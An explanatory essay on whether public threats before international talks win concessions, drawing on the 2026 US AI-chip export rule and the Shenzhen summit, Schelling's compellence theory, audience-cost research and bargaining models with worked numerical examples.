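# Do public threats before international negotiations win concessions?

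## What is a threat made before negotiations, and what can it change?

On 16 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce released a rule that tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Three days later President Donald Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in Shenzhen.

Governments often make threats shortly before negotiations. According to the Korea Times article *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Trump often makes punitive technology threats against China, or takes action, before such meetings. Other governments have done the same with tariffs, sanctions and military deadlines. The government making the threat (the sender) usually hopes to negotiate from a stronger position. The government facing the demand (the target) may then concede more than it otherwise would have. But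 it may also harden its position because the threat was public, in which case the sender has used up effort and goodwill and gets less.

### Compellent and deterrent threats

The basic terms come from "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A deterrent threat aims to stop the target from doing something, while a compellent threat aims to make the target do something or undo something it has already done. In Schelling's example, a driver who parks across a road makes a deterrent threat by staying there, because the other driver then decides whether they collide. To clear the road, the other driver has to make a compellent threat by driving at the parked car too fast to stop, and hope that its owner moves.

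So the sender of a compellent threat has to act first, and faces other difficulties too. The threat needs a deadline that leaves the target enough time to comply, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. The demand is also harder to make clear, because "go back" doesn't specify how far, while "stop where you are" needs no explanation. Compliance is also easy for others to see. When China left Quemoy alone, an island off its coast that Taiwan's government held, Chinese leaders never had to admit that American threats had influenced them. Soviet leaders could not hide that they were yielding to pressure in 1962, when they pulled their missiles out of Cuba during an American naval blockade.

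Whether a threat counts as deterrent or compellent can depend on which side is judging it. The political scientist Todd Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, recounts a dispute over American warnings to China in the 1950s. In the American account, the warnings were deterrent because they protected Taiwan. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein replied that the warnings looked compellent from Beijing, because they forced China to accept the division of its country. Sechser classifies threats by material facts, calling a threat compellent if the sender demands a change in how things actually stand. This rule works well for counting cases, but it doesn't settle how the target sees the threat, and the target decides whether to yield.

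Sanctions are economic restrictions that a government imposes for a political purpose. Tariffs and export controls count as sanctions when the government ties them to a demand. An ultimatum is a demand with a deadline and a stated penalty for refusal. Schelling thought that compellence always needed a deadline. Sechser found that leaders rarely set an explicit one because they prefer to keep their options open, so most compellent threats fall short of ultimatums.

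Coercive diplomacy is the wider practice of using threats, limited force or limited sanctions to obtain a concession without a full war or embargo. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, NIDS (2019), gives the example of the United States, which since the 1990s has repeatedly combined sanctions with threats of military action to try to end North Korea's nuclear programme.

### Threats, measures in force and offers to lift them

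News reports tend to group together moves that put the target in quite different positions. For example, the phrase "threats or action" in The Korea Times covers two of them.

A conditional threat of a new measure leaves the target a choice. On 17 November, the day after the chip rule came out, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures "if the US persists", as The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The fuller wording in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) includes an appeal for consultation but no date or named penalty, so the statement falls well short of an ultimatum. By making the threat, China also switched from target to sender within a day, as can happen in a dispute like this one.

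A measure imposed before talks penalizes the other side before negotiations begin. The chip rule is one example. It took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim was to close a way around existing restrictions. Its announcement contained no demand on China and no terms for withdrawing the rule. US officials were also saying that export controls were not up for negotiation, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*.

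On a strict reading, then, the rule was not a compellent threat. If it works, it does so by keeping chips out of China's reach, which requires no cooperation from Beijing. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman nonetheless called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The label may be loose, but it matters to a sender because a target can react to a measure that comes with no demand much as it would to a demand.

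A measure already in force becomes compellent once the sender sets terms for ending it. Schelling observed that compellence often takes the form of a punishment that continues until the target acts, because the sender may have no other way to show commitment. In one of his cases, from June 1945, French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The French depended on those supplies, and the message worked.

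Like a threat, an offer to lift a measure already in force makes the target's treatment depend on what the target does. Often the sender suspends the measure for a fixed period instead of repealing it. A US export rule of September 2025 had extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was due to run out in late November 2026, as The Straits Times noted in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. As the end date approaches, the offer turns back into a threat, which the sender can carry out by doing nothing. This removes much of the difficulty Schelling saw in having to make the first move.

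### Attending, conceding, signing, complying

The target of a threat can do four separate things: attend the talks, concede (shift its position towards what the sender demanded), sign a text, and comply (do what it promised). Asking only whether the threat worked does not distinguish between them.

The Shenzhen summit shows the difference between attending talks and making concessions. Attendance was never a problem. Two days after the chip rule came out, Xi broke with nearly five decades of precedent to greet Trump at the airport, The Straits Times reported. Concessions are harder to find. Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) had no details of what these were or when anyone would negotiate them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans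 should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement counts as a concession unless one side had previously resisted it.

A signed agreement can also settle little. On the same trip, Trump signed a trade agreement with Thailand, but WGCU reported that it marked only the "substantial conclusion" of negotiations, with details still open.

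Compliance needs the most careful definition. Sechser grades it as full, partial or absent, and he doesn't count results that the sender takes by force. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990 and an American-led coalition drove it out, so the threat failed even though the sender got what it wanted. He also excludes cases where the target later does what was demanded for some other reason. Iran rejected American demands to free the embassy hostages in 1979 and released them in 1981, after the threat of force had faded.

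A threat can help with one of these outcomes and harm another. A deadline might bring a reluctant government to the talks but make it harder for that government to concede anything, because the deadline is public. Or a government may denounce the demand and stay away from the talks, but quietly change its policy.

### The concession condition

A small piece of arithmetic helps to keep these effects apart. It is a simplification, useful for ordering evidence of very different kinds, and nobody should mistake it for a measured law. Consider a target that weighs refusing against conceding, with everything in the same units:

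- *p* is the chance that the penalty follows if the target refuses.
- *q* is the chance that the penalty falls even if the target complies.
- *c* is what the penalty would cost the target.
- *v* is the value to the target of the thing demanded.
- *h* is the political cost of being seen to yield.
- *f* is the cost of further demands that yielding invites.

Refusal has an expected cost of *p* × *c*. Concession costs *v* + *h* + *f*, plus the remaining risk of the penalty, *q* × *c*. The target does better by conceding when the second total is smaller than the first, and rearranging gives the concession condition:

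(*p* − *q*) × *c* > *v* + *h* + *f*

Schelling had already put most of this in words. He wrote that the target must find the demand less unattractive than the threatened consequences (*v*), and that it must not lose so much prestige or self-respect by the manner of complying that the loss outweighs the threat (*h*). He raised *f* with the Cuban case, where the Americans might have had second thoughts about the antiaircraft batteries as well once the missiles had gone. The difference *p* − *q* reflects his insistence in another chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that the pain has to appear contingent on the victim's behaviour, so a threat needs an assurance to go with it.

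*Deterrence theory*, an encyclopaedia article, gives the simpler, familiar formula for deterrence, which compares the probability of punishment times its cost with the probability of success times its benefit. The formula has no term for humiliation, which makes some sense, since a government that holds back has rarely had to yield publicly.

As an invented example, suppose a government wants its neighbour to drop a subsidy worth 3 to the neighbour, and threatens a tariff that would cost the neighbour 10. The neighbour expects no further demands (*f* = 0) and sees a one-in-ten chance that the tariff will come anyway (*q* = 0.1). The government can deliver the threat privately or announce it.

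| | Private threat | Public threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the penalty follows refusal (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Political cost of yielding (*h*) | 0 | 4 |
| Left side, (*p* − *q*) × *c* | 4 | 6 |
| Right side, *v* + *h* + *f* | 3 | 7 |
| Result | Target concedes | Target refuses |

The public threat is the more credible of the two, perhaps because a leader who backs down from a public threat is punished politically at home (an audience cost). It still fails because publicity added 2 to the left side and 4 to the right, and the sender would have had to raise *p* above 0.8 to make up for that.

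In general, if *q* and *f* do not change, going public strengthens the threat only when the rise in *p*, multiplied by *c*, is larger than the rise in *h*. The result would be reversed if the subsidy were worth 5 and yielding in public brought an added loss of only 0.5. The private threat would then fail (4 against 5) and the public one would succeed (6 against 5.5). The debate about public threats is largely about which of these two examples better resembles real governments.

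Schelling thought the American bombing of North Vietnam changed both sides of the inequality. In his account, the bombing could increase Hanoi's desire to comply, but it also made complying harder, because any step towards American wishes would now look like submission. He thought this was an argument for sometimes leaving demands vague or passing them on in private. Journalists who know exactly what the sender wants can tell when the target gives it up.

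The condition treats a government as one person making a calculation, an analogy that Schelling warned against taking too far. The officials who decide may have staked their careers on refusing, and the penalty may fall on others who have no say. *p* and *q* are also the target's beliefs, which can be wrong. And a real target can often offer half of what the sender wants, which the inequality leaves out.

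The kind of measure still matters, because it affects both *p* and *q*. A target facing a conditional threat may doubt that the penalty will ever come, so *p* is uncertain. Once the sender has imposed the measure, *p* is the chance that it stays in place if the target refuses, which may be close to 1. But if the sender offers no terms for lifting it, *q* is also close to 1, so the left side is close to 0 however painful the measure is. With *c* = 10 and *p* = 1, a credible offer that cuts *q* from 1 to 0.2 raises the left side from 0 to 8.

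By the official account, the chip rule belonged at the zero end of that range, since Washington had named no Chinese action that would end it. Chinese officials may not have believed that account. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that they would "certainly" bring up export controls in the talks anyway. They would have little reason to do so if they thought *q* was exactly 1.

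## Why might a public threat be more believable than a private one?

A government that would never carry out a threat can want a concession just as much as one that would. If neither loses anything by making the threat, both will make it, and the target learns nothing from it, so *p* in the concession condition does not change. A sender that would carry out its threat therefore needs a way to show it.

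Suppose a sender makes a private threat and the target refuses to concede. Carrying out the penalty would leave the sender 4 units worse off overall, while dropping the matter would leave it no worse off, so the sender drops it. A target that understands the sender's position will expect this and refuse.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat more believable. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which they incur only if they fail to follow through, or sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops.

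Tying hands changes the sender's later choice by making it worse to back down. Suppose the same sender makes its threat publicly and would now lose 5 at home by backing down. If the target refuses, the sender still loses 4 by acting but would lose 5 by retreating, so it acts. Dan Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) traces the idea to Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s as a way for the United States to convince others that it would go to war for interests all over the world.

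The amount at stake matters a lot. In another invented example, a target doesn't know which of three governments it faces. Government A would gain 1 by carrying out the penalty, B would lose 4 and C would lose 7. The target thinks all three are equally likely, and all three would make the threat.

| Cost of backing down | Which governments would act | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (private threat) | A | 1/3 |
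| 3 | A | 1/3 |
| 5 | A and B | 2/3 |
| 8 | A, B and C | 1 |

An audience cost of 3 doesn't make the threat more believable, because B would still rather back down. Publicity raises *p* only when the audience cost is larger than some possible sender's net cost of acting. A public threat is also dangerous for the sender. If C faces an audience cost of 8 and the target refuses anyway, C has to impose a penalty that costs it 7.

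Fearon's earlier article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), models a whole crisis this way. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience costs of backing down grow as the public confrontation goes on. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, two critics of the theory, describe two effects in the model. A leader who is willing to run up audience costs reveals that he is resolved. A leader who was not resolved at the start can become "locked in" when these costs grow so high that he would rather fight than back down. The side that is visibly locked in first gets its way. If both sides lock themselves in before either notices, they may fight over something that neither thought worth a war when the crisis began.

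Sinking costs, which means spending money that can't be recovered, can show the target how much a sender cares about a concession, but it doesn't change what the sender will want to do later. Suppose a concession is worth 10 to one sender and 5 to another. Spending 6 to show how much it cares is worthwhile only for the first, so a target that sees a sender spend 6 can infer which one it faces. But the money is gone whatever happens next, so a sender that would have lost 4 on balance by carrying out its threat would still lose 4 after spending it.

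In practice the two remedies often come together. Branislav Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) points out that mobilizing does both. A government sinks costs because it pays for the mobilization whatever the outcome, and it ties its hands because mobilizing improves its chances in a war, which makes fighting more attractive. Because of this combination, some leaders bluff in Slantchev's model, whereas no leader bluffs with either kind of signal in Fearon's 1997 model.

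A measure imposed before talks mostly resembles sinking costs, because a tariff or an export control starts costing the sender's own importers or exporters money on the day it takes effect. The cost continues for as long as the measure does, so it is also close to what Kai Quek calls installment costs in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Quek tested four kinds of costly signal experimentally and found that each could improve credibility when the costs were high. The measure may also tie the leader's hands to some extent, since a leader who lifts it and gets nothing in return can expect critics to call this a retreat.

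However, a measure that hurts the sender is a good signal only if the sender would not have taken it anyway. The US chip rule may not meet this condition. Washington presented it as closing a loophole, so officials in Beijing could have concluded that the Americans wanted the rule for its own sake. If so, the rule gave them little evidence of whether Washington would accept a further loss to punish a refusal in the talks. The losses from an export control also fall first on companies, and they hurt the government only to the extent that it cares about them.

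### Do voters punish empty threats?

Tying hands works only if voters (or whoever else can remove a leader) punish a leader who threatens and then backs down. This is hard to check against the historical record, because leaders who know they would be punished for retreating will avoid threats they might have to retreat from, and the punishment will rarely happen. The cases in which leaders did back down will tend to be those in which they expected to go unpunished.

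To get around this selection effect, Michael Tomz asked survey respondents about invented crises. His article *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) offered the first direct evidence of audience costs. Scholars had disagreed even about whether voters would punish a leader for backing down. Some expected voters to care only about how the crisis turned out, and others thought voters might give a leader credit for trying before giving in.

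Tomz described one of the experiments in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (2009). A nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. Half read that the US president stayed out, and the rest read that he threatened to use force and then did nothing. In both versions the invader won. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president had handled the situation, compared with 33% of the other group. The difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval from 10 to 22) is the audience cost.

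The finding seems to hold outside the United States. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) ran an audience-cost experiment and three other well-known foreign policy experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, and found that the results generalized well. However, they tested only the direction of the effects, not their size, and all seven countries are democracies.

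A gap of 16 points doesn't show that a president would carry out a threat. A threat commits a leader when backing down would hurt them more than acting, and Tomz had compared backing down only with staying out. For *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck (2011) ran two large survey experiments on representative samples. They measured presidential approval after each way a crisis could end: the president stays out, the other country concedes, the president backs down, the United States wins a war, or it fights and fails. They found that audience costs could be large enough for a president to do better in the polls by fighting a war he wouldn't win than by backing down. So backing down can hurt a leader more than acting, as in the first example (5 against 4), at least when the harm is measured in points of approval.

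The wording of a threat mattered a lot, because leaders could abandon vague threats more easily than specific ones. Trager and Vavreck contrast President George H. W. Bush's statement that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand" with President John F. Kennedy's announcement that ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba would be turned back. Bush could have backed down more easily than Kennedy. By this measure, Beijing's unspecific warning after the chip rule did very little to commit it to acting.

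Approval also depended on the president's party. Democrats kept more approval than Republicans after a lost war, while Republicans had higher approval after peaceful outcomes. Some of these partisan differences were larger than the effect of winning or losing the war. A foreign government would have to know all this to judge whether an American president is really committed, which is a lot to expect.

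Tariffs may be an exception to this pattern. In *Trade Rage* (2021), Don Casler and Richard Clark ran similar experiments in January and April 2019, during the first US-China trade war. A hypothetical president faced a trade deficit with China, Canada or an unnamed country, and either did nothing, threatened tariffs and backed down, or threatened tariffs and imposed them. Respondents rated the president lower for making the threat and for imposing the tariffs, but they generally supported backing down. Casler and Clark attribute this to consumers not wanting to pay for the tariffs.

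Voters' disapproval in such experiments can commit a leader to a threat only if the leader can avoid it by following through. If voters dislike the threat itself, the leader has already lost their approval by the time the target responds, whatever the leader does next. In *Trade Rage*, the president's incentive is instead to back down, because voters make that easier. A target that reads American opinion polls might then see a public tariff threat as no more binding than a private one.

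It's not clear how far this extends beyond tariffs. Casler and Clark cite other research in which threats of economic sanctions in general did produce audience costs. They also ran their survey when tariffs were constantly in the news and people could easily connect them with prices. Voters are less likely to notice what an export control on AI chips costs them, so a president who abandoned one might get less sympathy.

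### Do leaders expect to be punished?

Audience costs affect a leader's behaviour only if the leader believes in them. In 2006, Tomz and three students at Stanford University interviewed 75 members of Britain's House of Commons and gave 47 of them much the same story as the American respondents. Among those who read that the prime minister had made an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. The groups were small (27 and 20 members), so the gap of 44 points could plausibly be as small as 19 or as large as 66. Even a 19-point gap would be larger than the effect Tomz had measured among American voters.

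Tomz's team also asked the members who was more likely to lose power by backing down, a democratic leader or a dictator. Much of the theory assumes it is the democrat, because voting a leader out is easier than staging a coup. Only 46% of the members agreed, while 32% chose the dictator and 22% saw no difference. Several argued that dictators depend on looking strong and have nobody to share the blame with. They also noted that a dictator who loses power is often killed, while a former prime minister can retire. If they are right, leaders in Beijing or Moscow may also find it hard to back down from a public threat, although outsiders will find it harder to judge how hard.

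### The case from history

Snyder and Borghard studied the histories of crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Indian War and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any in which audience costs made a difference.

One reason is that leaders rarely make the kind of threat the theory depends on. Snyder and Borghard cite an older study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a commitment the sender did not already have. Leaders usually warned of "grave consequences" and left the time, place and nature of the response open. When they did issue a clear ultimatum, they had almost always already decided to fight. In those cases the ultimatum is a good sign that the sender will act, but issuing it publicly did not create the willingness to act.

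Leaders who want to back out of a threat also have plenty of excuses. They can say the other side did something slightly different from what the threat covered, or that a concession on another issue has made action unnecessary. They can carry out the threat in a minor way, such as by boycotting the Olympics. Fearon acknowledged in 1997 that leaders often make ambiguous threats and later back down, which his model doesn't predict.

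The other objections concern the two audiences for a threat, the leader's own voters and the target government. In Snyder and Borghard's cases, voters cared more about whether a policy was wise than whether the leader had been consistent. They found no instance in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. Audience costs did appear in a few cases, but there the public was already hawkish and had often pushed the leader into making the threat, so it is hard to tell whether voters were punishing a broken promise or a soft policy. National honour could also be at stake when a leader had made no threat. And the authoritarian governments that democracies threatened did not understand democratic politics in the way the theory requires. An audience cost that the target doesn't know about may still bind the sender, but it doesn't raise *p*,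 the target's belief.

Other historical and statistical work points the same way. According to the encyclopaedia article *Audience cost*, Marc Trachtenberg (2012) analysed a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of audience costs. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012), re-examined statistics that seemed to show that democracies make more effective threats. The datasets contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. In Sechser's own collection of compellent threats, democracies succeeded no more often than other states.

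Defenders of the theory can reply that audience costs should rarely appear in the historical record, because leaders avoid bluffs that voters would punish. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but say they do so mainly because empty threats are bad policy. Both explanations predict that voters will rarely have punished leaders for bluffing, so counting such cases can't show which is right. Trachtenberg's and Snyder and Borghard's evidence about the reasoning inside governments is more damaging to the theory. If audience costs were as central as Fearon claimed, officials should have discussed them more often than they did.

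The evidence from Downes and Sechser is easier to answer. A credible threat can still fail because the target values what it would have to give up, or can't risk being seen to yield. Democracies and dictatorships might succeed equally often because democracies make more believable threats but also ask for more, or because dictators face audience costs too, as a third of the British members thought.

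There is also some direct evidence that politicians take costly signals from abroad seriously. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, 2018) reports an experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and the Israeli public. Both groups thought a country was more resolved when it had tied its hands or sunk costs. But Knesset members are democratic politicians who know how voters behave, so the result doesn't answer the objection about authoritarian targets.

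A democratic leader's public threat may also be informative because the target can see whether the opposition party supports it. Kenneth Schultz, another political scientist, argued that the threat needs this support to be credible. If the opposition does support it, the target has reason to raise *p*, even if no voter would ever punish the leader for backing down.

### Comparing public and private threats directly

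Most of this research is about whether backing down hurts whoever made the threat. Only a few researchers have compared the credibility of the same threat made in public and in private.

*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024) reports a conjoint experiment in which 1,203 US citizens read descriptions of a crisis. Several features of the crisis varied at random, so that the researcher could separate the effect of each. Both kinds of threat made respondents think it more likely that a country would stand firm, and public threats had a slightly larger effect. The results also support the idea that the effect of a public threat depends on politics in the sender's country, such as how hawkish its public is. This fits Snyder and Borghard's observation that audience costs appear where voters already wanted a hard line.

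Another conjoint experiment published that year varied the precision and severity of the threat, the reason the leader gave for it, and whether the leader delivered it publicly or privately. Public or private delivery made hardly any detectable difference to the threat's credibility. Precise threats were more credible. Threats that leaders justified by appealing to reputation were less credible, which counts against the idea that leaders can commit themselves by announcing that their reputation is at stake.

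Survey respondents, however, read one short description with nothing to distract them. Real officials receive thousands of messages, and Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min (2018) argue in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* that this favours private ones. A public statement has to serve allies, voters and rivals at once, and the government may be making several other statements at the same time. In October 1973, for instance, the Nixon administration openly raised the alert level of US forces to show the Soviet Union its resolve during the Yom Kippur War. Many Soviet leaders were puzzled and concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from Watergate.

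Katagiri and Min tested their argument on the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. The crisis began when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. He withdrew the demand when they stood firm, then issued a second ultimatum in 1961. Katagiri and Min collected over 18,000 documents. State Department telegrams recorded what Soviet officials said in private, transcripts from an American monitoring service recorded what they said in public, and White House papers showed how American leaders interpreted these statements. Katagiri and Min coded a sample by hand for signs that the Soviet side was willing to use force, and trained a statistical model to code the rest. They also identified 91 hostile actions from newspaper reports, mostly detentions or delays of Western military convoys.

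They then tested whether White House concern rose in the weeks when each kind of signal increased. Actions had the largest effect. In their main model, which counts only statements by senior Soviet officials and controls for other events, one more hostile action eventually raised the number of worried White House documents by 11.6% of its weekly average, compared with 5.4% for one more private threat and 2.8% for one more public threat. The larger effect of private threats contradicts the theory of tying hands, which ranks public statements above private ones.

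The case for ranking private threats above public ones is weaker than the case for ranking actions above both. In that model, the estimate for public statements is very imprecise (a coefficient of 0.048 with a standard error of 0.065, against 0.092 and 0.034 for private ones), so the gap could easily be due to chance. The gap is clearer when Katagiri and Min count statements by everyone, including minor officials and the state media, but many of those were unlikely to worry the White House. The outcome is also a count of documents, and a private message from Khrushchev may produce more documents than a speech even if no one believes it more. The threats also came from a dictatorship, and under Fearon's theory threats should be more binding when leaders answer to voters.

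Their point about noise also applies to democracies. In a short article on the study, Min says he thinks fears that Trump's threats against North Korea in 2017 and early 2018 would commit him to a war were overblown, because his statements were inconsistent and other members of his administration were saying milder things. Min adds that troop deployments and joint exercises with South Korea arguably did more for American credibility than the tweets.

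On this evidence, publicity usually raises *p* a little. It may raise it much more when a leader names a specific penalty, the public already wants a hard line, and the target knows enough about the sender's politics to see that backing down would hurt the leader politically. For a tariff threat that voters dislike, publicity may add nothing. The subsidy example used a rise in *p* of 0.2, which is probably generous for an ordinary threat. With a rise of 0.05, publicity would add only 0.5 to the left side of the concession condition instead of 2, and even a slight loss of face for the target could outweigh that gain.

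## What happens when one side, or both, makes a public commitment before talks?

The concession condition leaves out compromises and any public commitment by the target. The political scientists Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar (2005) include both in their bargaining model in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*. In their model, a negotiator who has publicly promised a good deal tends to get a better one. But if both sides have made such promises, both can end up worse off than if neither had.

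### How a public demand becomes leverage

In the model, two negotiators divide something with a total value of 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts, which ends the talks, or makes a counterproposal in the next round. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any deal by a discount factor, δ, which is less than 1. With δ = 0.9, a deal worth 0.50 now is worth 0.45 one round later.

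Before the talks, each negotiator can publicly announce the smallest share it will accept. It can still settle for less, but it then suffers a domestic political penalty, called an audience cost, equal to φ times the shortfall. If φ = 1, a negotiator who demanded 0.60 and settles for 0.50 loses 0.10, so the deal is worth only 0.40 to that negotiator.

Without public demands, whoever proposes first keeps 0.53 and offers 0.47. The other side accepts because it could get at most 0.53 a round later if it refused, which is worth 0.47 now. If each side has an equal chance of proposing first, each expects 0.50.

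Now suppose that only side 1 faces a cost at home for falling short (φ₁ = 1, φ₂ = 0). In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, side 1 demands

(1 + φ₁) / (1 + δ + φ₁ + φ₂)

which comes to 2/2.9, or 0.69. Side 1 also gets this share when it proposes first. When side 2 proposes first, it has to offer enough to stop side 1 from waiting a round, which would be worth 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62. An offer of 0.62 isn't enough, because it is 0.07 short of the demand and side 1 would lose another 0.07 at home by accepting it. Side 2 has to offer about 0.655. Averaged over who goes first, side 1 expects a payoff of about 0.66 and side 2 expects 0.33.

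If side 1 demanded more, say 0.80, its average share would rise slightly, from 0.67 to 0.70. But it would fall short of its demand whichever side proposed first, and the penalty at home would reduce its payoff to 0.60. Side 1's best demand is therefore the largest one it can obtain when it proposes first.

### When both sides make demands

Often both governments make public commitments before talks, as Washington and Beijing did when they exchanged trade threats in October 2025. If φ = 1 for both sides, the formula gives each a demand of 2/3.9, or 0.51. The two demands add up to slightly more than the whole pie, so one side always has to fall short. The payoffs, with side 1's first, are:

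| | Side 2 makes no public demand | Side 2 makes a public demand |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 makes no public demand | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.66 |
| Side 1 makes a public demand | 0.66, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.49 |

Side 1 gains by making a public demand whether side 2 keeps quiet (0.66 instead of 0.50) or makes a demand too (0.49 instead of 0.33). The same is true of side 2. The two sides are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both make demands and each gets 0.49, although each would have got 0.50 if both had kept quiet.

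A mutual promise to keep quiet wouldn't help much, since each side would gain by breaking it. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason for secret negotiations. If voters don't know that talks are happening or what their government has asked for, they can't punish it for getting less. This works only if the talks stay secret, and each government has a reason to leak. In this example, a government that leaked its demand while the other stayed silent would raise its payoff from 0.50 to 0.66.

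The dilemma in this model is mild, however, because each side loses only about 0.01. Even if φ were very large for both, each would still expect at least 0.475 with δ = 0.9, and more patient negotiators would lose less.

The dilemma also disappears if one side faces much higher costs at home than the other. If φ is 3 for side 1 and 1 for side 2, and both make public demands, side 1 expects 0.64 and side 2 expects 0.32. Side 1 would get only 0.50 in secret talks, so it has no reason to agree to them. Under the formula, side 1 prefers public demands on both sides to silence on both sides whenever δ × φ₁ is larger than φ₂. With δ = 0.9, both governments prefer secrecy only if their costs are within roughly 10% of each other. Leventoğlu and Tarar also limit the dilemma to negotiators with fairly similar costs.

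The model therefore better explains why one government gains from publicity than why both lose. A government facing an angry public or a hostile legislature has an advantage over one that can accept any deal, provided the other side knows about this domestic pressure.

### From demands to threats

In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, negotiators announce demands but not penalties for refusing them. A compellent threat contains both, and each affects the bargaining differently.

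The demand fits the model directly. If a president says publicly that a trading partner must cut a tariff from 20% to 5%, and then accepts 10%, critics can measure the shortfall. If the president says only that the partner must "do better", there is hardly any shortfall to measure, so φ has little effect. Trager and Vavreck found the same difference between specific and vague threats. The US Commerce Department's rule on remote access to AI chips, issued three days before the Shenzhen summit, contained no demand on China, so it gave Washington no leverage of this kind. US officials' statements that export controls were not up for negotiation come closer, since they amount to a public demand for everything on that issue.

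The penalty changes what happens while there is no deal. A tariff that lasts until the talks succeed can be treated, roughly, as making delay worse for the target. The economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 alternating-offers model, which Leventoğlu and Tarar build on, allows each side its own discount factor. If the tariff lowers the target's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 and the sender's stays at 0.9, the sender's expected share rises from 0.50 to 0.68 without any public commitment. If the tariff hurts both sides equally and lowers both factors to 0.8, the sender's expected share stays at 0.50.

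A penalty that hurts the sender can make its threat more credible, as sinking costs do, because it shows that the sender is willing to suffer. But it can still fail to improve the deal, because it also makes the sender more eager for the suffering to stop.

The target can respond with a public commitment of its own. If it announces that it will never give in to pressure, any concession breaks that commitment and hurts it politically at home. In the concession condition, this harm is part of *h*, the political damage from being seen to yield. A government can therefore raise its own *h* deliberately to make a threat against it less likely to work. The sender may provoke such an announcement by making its demand in public.

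### How talks can fail

In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, the side that receives the first proposal accepts it. Each side knows exactly how much the other would lose by backing down, so neither makes an offer the other would refuse. When both sides commit publicly, the deal is slightly worse for both, but they still always reach an agreement.

The economist Vincent Crawford dropped this assumption in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). In his model, two negotiators make demands before they know how hard it will be to back down. Each then learns how hard it would be for them, but not for the other. Both may find that they can't back down, and then the talks fail even though a deal would have benefited both.

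Rohan Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) gives a simpler version. Two sides announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, each side chooses whether to keep its own demand or accept what the other has offered. The penalty for backing down turns out to be either zero or more than the whole amount being divided, and a side facing the larger penalty is stuck with its demand.

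Suppose each side has a one-in-five chance of being unable to back down from its public demand. Splitting the pie equally would be safe, but side 1 considers demanding 0.60 of it while side 2 demands 0.50. A side that can back down then does best by doing so. If both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what is left over.

| Which side is stuck | Chance | Side 1 gets | Side 2 gets |
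|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Side 1 only | 16% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Side 2 only | 16% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 4% | 0 | 0 |

Side 1 gets 0.53 on average, which is better than 0.50, so it takes the risk. Side 2 has the same incentive. If both demand 0.60, each expects 0.48, and a side that alone went back to demanding 0.50 would expect only 0.43. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but with a 4% chance that the talks collapse.

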